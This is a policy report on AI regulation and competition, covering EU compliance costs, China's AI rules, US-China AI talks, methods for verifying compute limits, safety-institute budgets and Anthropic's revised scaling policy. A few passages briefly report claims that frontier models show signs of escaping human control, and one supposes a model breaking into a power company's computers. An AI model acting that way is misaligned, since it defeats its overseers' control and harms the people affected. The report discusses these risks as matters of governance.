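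Regulation can still do damage beyond compliance costs. Investors may avoid a company because they expect strict rules later, and a small firm has fewer sales to spread its legal costs over. The Commission now accepts that some compliance costs could be higher than it first estimated. Experience with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, also gives reason for concern. Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after it took effect. Some of those apps may have had few users or handled data poorly, but the number of new apps also fell by half.

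Niestadt reports that researchers disagree about the AI Act's likely effect. Some expect its transparency requirements to slow innovation, while others think clear rules will make customers more willing to buy AI. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, supported the Omnibus but warned that "simplification alone will not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technologies". It asked public authorities to favour European suppliers, which could bring those firms revenue as well as lower costs. The Act could be a significant expense for a start-up selling recruitment software, but for a European company trying to train a frontier model, paying for the chips is a much larger problem.

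## China's AI rules and its talks with the United States

A common argument against slowing AI development in the United States or Europe is that China would continue anyway. The evidence is mixed. China already makes developers register a chatbot before they offer it to the public, and the Communist Party's main journal now warns that AI could escape human control. But China has not proposed slowing frontier development, and its binding rules deal mostly with illegal content. In 2026 it agreed with the United States to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. By early December the two governments had published few details of the talks or the channel.

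### What Chinese law requires

China has no general AI law. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has issued rules for particular services since 2022. General cybersecurity law also covers AI companies.

| Rules | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that could influence public opinion |
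| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Assess the service's safety and register it before offering it to the public |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's hidden data |
| Cybersecurity incidents | November 2025 | Report serious incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Meet general security duties, with fines of up to 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) |

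A technical standard for assessing generative AI services requires developers to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from undermining the political system to discrimination and copyright infringement. In a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of forbidden test questions but no more than 5 per cent of permitted ones, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that CAC officials also test models directly. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed registration.

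The CAC enforces the rules mainly by controlling access to the market, since it can order the removal of an unregistered service. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Fines matter less, and the maximum under the Cybersecurity Law is close to the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53.

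China does not put speed above everything else, or it would not make its companies go through this. Its labelling duty also began 11 months before the EU's was due to start. But the delay to companies protects the party's control over information, which Beijing values highly. It may be less willing to slow them down to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen.

### Catastrophic risk and the November announcements

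None of these rules requires developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could resist its operators' control. The generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public and exempt research and internal use. A Chinese company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it in its own laboratory without registering it. Unlike the rules in the EU and California, China's also set no threshold of training compute above which stricter duties apply.

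China's voluntary documents cover more risks than its binding rules. Chinese standards bodies included loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a safety framework published in September 2025. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. Like the White House Accord, these commitments carry no penalties.

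Binding rules may follow. On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency, the NDRC, said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The State Council had planned a general AI law in 2023 but dropped it from its legislative programme by 2025, so the announcement revives an old project. These standards could cover the training and internal use that current rules exempt, but the NDRC may mean little more than more technical standards for public services.

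Two weeks later the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

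The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its officials, so the passage shows at least that officials are now allowed to discuss the danger openly. But the passage is only one sentence in a long essay. Qing gives more space to poor countries' lack of AI and the failings of international institutions, and blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying the trust needed for cooperation. The essay also appeared two days before an international summit in Shenzhen, when Beijing had an interest in sounding responsible.

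A shorter version on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for safety "red lines" and human control of AI, but also for leaving industry room to experiment. It says countries should choose their own regulatory models and begin cooperating in less sensitive areas, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. An earlier comment on the site, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), rejects giving up AI development and recommends faster governance instead. It criticises the United States for paying too little attention to safety and the EU for regulating so strictly that it discourages innovation. These articles do not commit China to slowing AI development, either alone or with the United States.

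### Whether Beijing is racing

How China would respond to American restraint depends partly on what it wants. Some researchers, including Rendall and colleagues, think Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. On that view, China would still have reasons to put AI in factories if the United States slowed its frontier AI development, but the slowdown would not prompt China to race for superintelligence.

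Some of these researchers also argue that talk of a race could start one. In 2018 Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that such talk is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes haste seem necessary and cooperation naive. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) finds little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence and argues that American claims to the contrary could push it to start.

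This could happen in a few steps. American officials say the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, and they restrict China's supply of chips for that reason. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to dominate them, so they spend more on domestic chips and large computing clusters. American officials then cite the clusters as proof of a race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the China analyst Paul Triolo, traces the export controls partly to the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. Beijing's push for self-reliance looks like the second step, although China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

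Those who see strategic intent reply that China's published plans are a poor guide to what it will do once the stakes are obvious. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Communist Party would eventually make an all-out effort to reach superintelligence, using espionage to obtain American methods and its industrial strength to build more generating capacity than the United States. China's modest computing targets could also reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition, in which case Beijing might race as soon as it had enough.

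Chinese writers also use competitive language. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, Zhou Li (2026) writes that every major country treats AI as a key to the "commanding heights" of future development, and closely tracks how Chinese models rank. Spreading AI widely can also be a strategy for gaining power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have historically gained more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it first. If China wants AI in every factory, it may therefore be competing hard without racing to build superintelligence.

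China's handling of its best models is better evidence of its intentions than its leaders' statements. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would have good reason to keep such models secret, yet Chinese companies still publish many of theirs. Publishing models can benefit a company commercially while it tries to catch up, so it doesn't rule out a later race. If Beijing banned these releases or moved the country's best chips into a single secret project, there would be a much stronger case that it was seeking such dominance.

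The claim that China would refuse to slow down is untested, because neither government has publicly offered to slow down if the other does. Aschenbrenner's prediction also supports the claim less than it seems to, because if Beijing would join the race only after seeing the United States close to winning, American restraint might delay the Chinese effort he fears.

### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

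In 2026, Trump and Xi first discussed limits on AI at their May meeting in Beijing, but they signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). The first formal dialogue took place in September, when officials met in the United States for their eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This made AI safety part of a tariff negotiation, which gave it regular meetings and senior attention but also made it easier for either side to trade away.

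Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September with an agreement to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due "by November 2026". The Chinese text, also quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it an "AI Dialogue" and put the exchange "in November". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's name for the technology, but Beijing evidently did not use it in its own announcement.

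Trump's support for the agreement was limited. At the summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American politicians attribute the same reason for not slowing down to China. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down appeals for closer cooperation.

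Beijing's ideas for the next round were more specific. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a Chinese state-media account, says that the September talks had been short of time and lists three subjects for November:

- **Grading risks.** The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour by a model amount to a serious loss of control.
- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report one.
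- **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and other countries would have a say too.

The account also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could begin building trust with China while the federal government moved slowly. The idea has limits because a state cannot make foreign policy or relax export controls.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described a similar but looser agenda on 10 November. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, without a commitment to slow development. Both governments have some experience with such tests, but Chinese regulators focus on forbidden content, while the American tests focus on dangerous abilities. Each could learn from the other's methods, but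 a model that passed one country's tests would not necessarily pass the other's.

A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. These details matter most in an emergency. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company's computers, for example, officials in Beijing would need to know within hours whether it was an accident or an attack, and they would need a reason to believe the answer.

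Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than Biden and Xi's statement in November 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. It could make it less likely that states automate military decisions and leave themselves less time to think in a crisis, a danger that Rendall and colleagues associate with a race. However, the word "major" could still allow autonomous weapons in smaller operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) mentions no military agreement, only Xi's call to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

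The November dialogue may not have taken place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published by Caixin on 24 November, still described it as scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session by 5 December. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have replaced it. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Abiri thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. That would go further than Washington has been willing to go, since its own pre-release tests are voluntary. Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the best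 defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

### What each side could check

Exchanging testing methods requires little trust, but a limit on development would require monitoring. In Gan's model of a joint pause, how long the pause can last depends largely on the cost of monitoring. AI is harder to monitor than missiles or aircraft because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it is hard to count.

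Each country can already watch the other's largest data centres by satellite, much as Epoch AI does at Horinger. This is probably easier for China, because American companies disclose more in permits and financial reports. But satellite images don't show whether the computers are training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

Satellites are therefore better at detecting the capacity for a very large training run than at detecting a small run. The table shows how many H100s it would take to finish training runs of three sizes in 100 days if the chips worked at a third of their rated 16-bit speed. The power figures assume computing equipment as efficient as OpenAI's at its Abilene site.

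| Size of final training run | H100s needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, 5.8 septillion operations | 2,000 | 1.6 MW |
| Recent frontier model, 100 septillion | 35,000 | 28 MW |
| Grok 4, 500 septillion (speculative) | 175,000 | 140 MW |

A training run the size of Grok 4's would need nearly as much power as Huawei's whole site at Horinger used in August 2026, and more if it used Chinese chips. The computers for Kimi K2.5's final run could fit into seven or eight of Nvidia's 2026 racks, in a building that would not stand out in satellite images. Satellites could therefore help verify a treaty that limited only the largest runs, but not one meant to stop every model as capable as Kimi K2.5.

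Counting chips at the factory would help, but the United States and China would first have to agree on how many each already has. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The difference is enough chips for 37 simultaneous training runs of 100 septillion operations each. China's domestic production is easier to estimate because a few companies make most of the chips and memory, though Huawei does not publish its output.

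Inspectors inside a data centre could learn much more. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been doing:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model in its memory.
2. The chip's owner keeps records of every large training run, including its data, code and intermediate versions of the model.
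3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that the fingerprints match the records. They repeat short parts of the training to make sure that the records are genuine.

The inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a tenth of the chips at a site had been used in a secret run and each of those chips held a fingerprint from it. A sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. The method fails if the owner can alter the fingerprints or has hidden other chips elsewhere.

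Verifying an AI treaty also requires access that the countries are unlikely to grant. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, while the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. An inspector who could confirm that a model is harmless might also learn how to copy it, so American companies would probably object to Chinese inspectors too.

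Engineers may be able to protect some of those secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. These methods could back each other up if one failed, but much of the equipment does not yet exist or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20 chip, so Beijing would be unlikely to trust monitoring chips designed only by Americans. The two countries would probably have to develop the equipment together, and neither has announced plans to do so.

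## Public money for AI safety beside money for infrastructure

Governments spend far less on finding out whether AI is dangerous than on the computers that run it. The main US testing body receives about $10 million a year, and its British counterpart £60 million (about $80 million). The American budget has barely changed since 2024, and the Trump administration has asked Congress to more than double it, so the gap is poor evidence that the race with China has lowered safety spending. Competition has more clearly affected the American body's tasks. It also contributed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a promise to pause development.

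### Safety bodies and their budgets

| Body | Budget | Staff | Can it compel companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, United States | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Not reported | No |
| Safety and compliance units of the AI Office, EU | No separate figure | 71 in August 2026 | Yes |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | £60 million in 2026/27 | More than 150 in early 2025 | No |
| CnAISDA, China | Not published | Not published | No |

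The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. Until the autumn of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models from companies that agree to take part and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* reports that the $10 million is a ceiling and comes out of at least $55 million that Congress set aside for NIST's AI research.

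Besides its money problems, CAISSI has lost two directors. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISSI has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task.

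The EU's AI Office has grown from about 85 people in early 2025 to more than 140. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit in 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower number in July. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reported 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

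Those posts are probably the "new team" of 38 described in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The Commission had expected to need the same number of new staff for the Digital Omnibus, not counting transfers. If these are the same posts, the recruits will mostly handle the office's added tasks and do little to relieve the staff who already supervise the largest models. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

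Recruitment has also been slow. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the job was still vacant when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* appeared in 2025. By August 2026, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed, and a panel of 60 outside experts had held its first meeting.

Britain's institute has the largest published budget of the four. The British science and technology ministry (DSIT, 2025) allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. DSIT says this is enough to "maintain current operations", but inflation will reduce what the money buys. A budget is also a poor measure of how much a safety body can make companies do. In early 2025 the institute had more than 150 staff but no AI law to enforce, as European Business Review pointed out. It therefore depends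 on companies' cooperation. The AI Office has fewer safety specialists, but it can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

China has no close equivalent. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, and much of its work is representing them abroad. The internet regulator, the CAC, does the compulsory testing, mostly for forbidden content. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested leading models for more dangerous abilities. China publishes no budgets for this work, so nobody outside the government can calculate what it spends on safety.

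### Thirty-two to one

The clearest figure for direct US spending on AI infrastructure is the $320 million that the Energy Department announced for the Genesis Mission in December 2025, which is 32 times CAISI's annual budget.

The $10 million leaves out safety research funded by the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, as well as the rest of NIST's AI work. The $320 million includes scientific models and research projects as well as computers, and the Energy Department may spend it over several years. That figure leaves out land, export finance and tax relief, which are probably worth much more.

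The ratio of infrastructure to safety spending depends heavily on what is counted. It falls to about 6 to 1 if all $55 million of NIST's AI research counts as safety spending. It rises sharply if tax relief counts as infrastructure spending, because the first-year tax saving on $100 billion of servers can reach 2,100 times CAISI's budget.

Even a perfectly measured ratio of safety spending to infrastructure spending would be weak evidence about the race, because computers are expensive and researchers are comparatively cheap. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, $10 million pays for about 260 kilowatts of data-centre capacity, enough for two Nvidia racks. The same money could employ a few dozen specialists for a year.

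Some infrastructure spending also pays for safety research, because researchers need powerful computers to test models and study how they work. Britain's institute, for example, has priority access to national AI supercomputers. A government that built a large computer and reserved part of it for safety research could improve safety even as its ratio of safety spending to infrastructure spending fell.

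A government can spend more on AI infrastructure than on AI safety without having a rival, just as it normally spends more on building roads than on inspecting them. Few people present Britain as a contender for world dominance in AI, yet it plans to spend up to £750 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. The supercomputer could cost three times as much as the AI Security Institute will receive over four years.

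### New names and new tasks

Changes over time are more informative because they show whether governments cut safety work as they talked more about competition. The British and American governments both set up "AI Safety Institutes" in 2023 and removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that February, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not bias or freedom of speech. He also presented the change as part of the government's plan for economic growth. The institute continued most of its work on dangerous AI abilities.

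The American change went further. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI still tests for dangerous abilities, but it must also assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and help ensure American dominance of technical standards. Although it once cooperated with foreign safety institutes, it must now represent American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by their governments.

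In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, among them tracking competition with China and encouraging foreign countries to adopt American AI. Only two of the five, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries, concerned security. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Testing Chinese models has a safety benefit because anyone can download them, but it takes time that CAISI's small staff could spend on American models.

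The race has also become an argument for giving CAISI more money. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), signed by members of Congress, called NIST's work on AI testing and security critical to maintaining America's "edge". In January Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" as one purpose of the increase, alongside tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. But the same request would cut the total budget of NIST, which houses CAISI, by more than a quarter, even excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added.

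Congress does not appear to have approved the increase. In November, ABC News still put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about what Congress had first allowed the institute in 2024. Funding has stayed flat under both Biden and Trump, so the Trump administration's hostility to regulation cannot fully explain it.

More money and a closer relationship with the White House could also make CAISSI less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit AI companies. Others think the arrangement could bring CAISSI more influence and funding. Interference would be easier to detect if CAISSI regularly published its test results, which is one reason the halt in reports matters.

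### Anthropic's promise to pause

Budgets show what governments choose to pay for, but companies make most of the decisions about how carefully to develop a model. Anthropic is a useful case for studying competitive pressure because it built its reputation on safety and had made an unusually specific promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic could not provide the protection in time, it promised to pause training until it could, regardless of what other companies did.

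Anthropic's policy had an exception, which the company clarified in October 2024. If a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, on the reasoning that its model would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

The third version of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It would still consider delaying development if it were leading the field and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant, but the policy does not require it to stop if it is slightly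 behind or believes it is.

Competitors were central to Anthropic's explanation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that a unilateral commitment made little sense while rivals were racing ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Gan's model of competing companies only partly supports this argument, because one company's restraint still reduces the chance of catastrophe in the model, though far less than a common rule does.

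Anthropic gave other reasons too. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without government help. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would encourage regulation, but the US government had moved in the opposite direction, partly because of talk of a race with China. A fast-growing company also has a commercial reason not to stop, whether or not it says so.

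Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw an early draft and welcomed its emphasis on regular public reports. But he warned that, with no fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever raising alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods for controlling risk were falling behind the models' abilities. Kaplan denied that Anthropic had reversed course and argued that frequent disclosure would hold the company accountable.

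Both may be right about part of the policy. Outsiders can now see more of Anthropic's reasoning, but they can no longer cite a fixed threshold and ask why the company has not stopped. California's SB 53 can punish a large developer for violating its published safety framework, but it lets the developer change the framework, even to remove commitments, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

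The case is fairly good evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave that reason. It is weaker evidence about a race between states. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so it would have faced much of the same pressure even if China had no AI industry.

### Experts' judgements of competitive pressure

Experts widely share the concern. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the pace of development can pressure developers to favour speed over managing risks, and makes it harder for governments to build up the expertise they need. They did not estimate how often this happens or how much safety work it prevents. They also described how, despite competition, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological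 weapons.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that companies and governments took no additional precautions.

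Competitive dynamics received an average score of 3.49, the same as AI systems' dangerous capabilities and among the highest in the study. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6. Their estimate fell below 10 per cent in a second scenario with practical safety measures, so they evidently thought governments and companies could reduce the risk.

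Saeri and colleagues caution that these percentages are averages of personal estimates and not "calibrated real-world frequencies". The interval reflects how much the experts' answers varied, so it could be narrow even if most of them were wrong. An event counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invest in seven weeks. An expert who expected a market crash and one who expected a pandemic could therefore have given the same answer.

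The study's definition of competitive dynamics covers both companies and "state-like actors", so the score cannot show which kind of competition worried the experts more. The definition also includes the claim that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the experts were judging how much harm this could do. The study did not test whether racing has that effect. Researchers would need to know how much staff time and compute each developer spent on safety before and after a rival released a better model, and developers do not regularly publish those figures.
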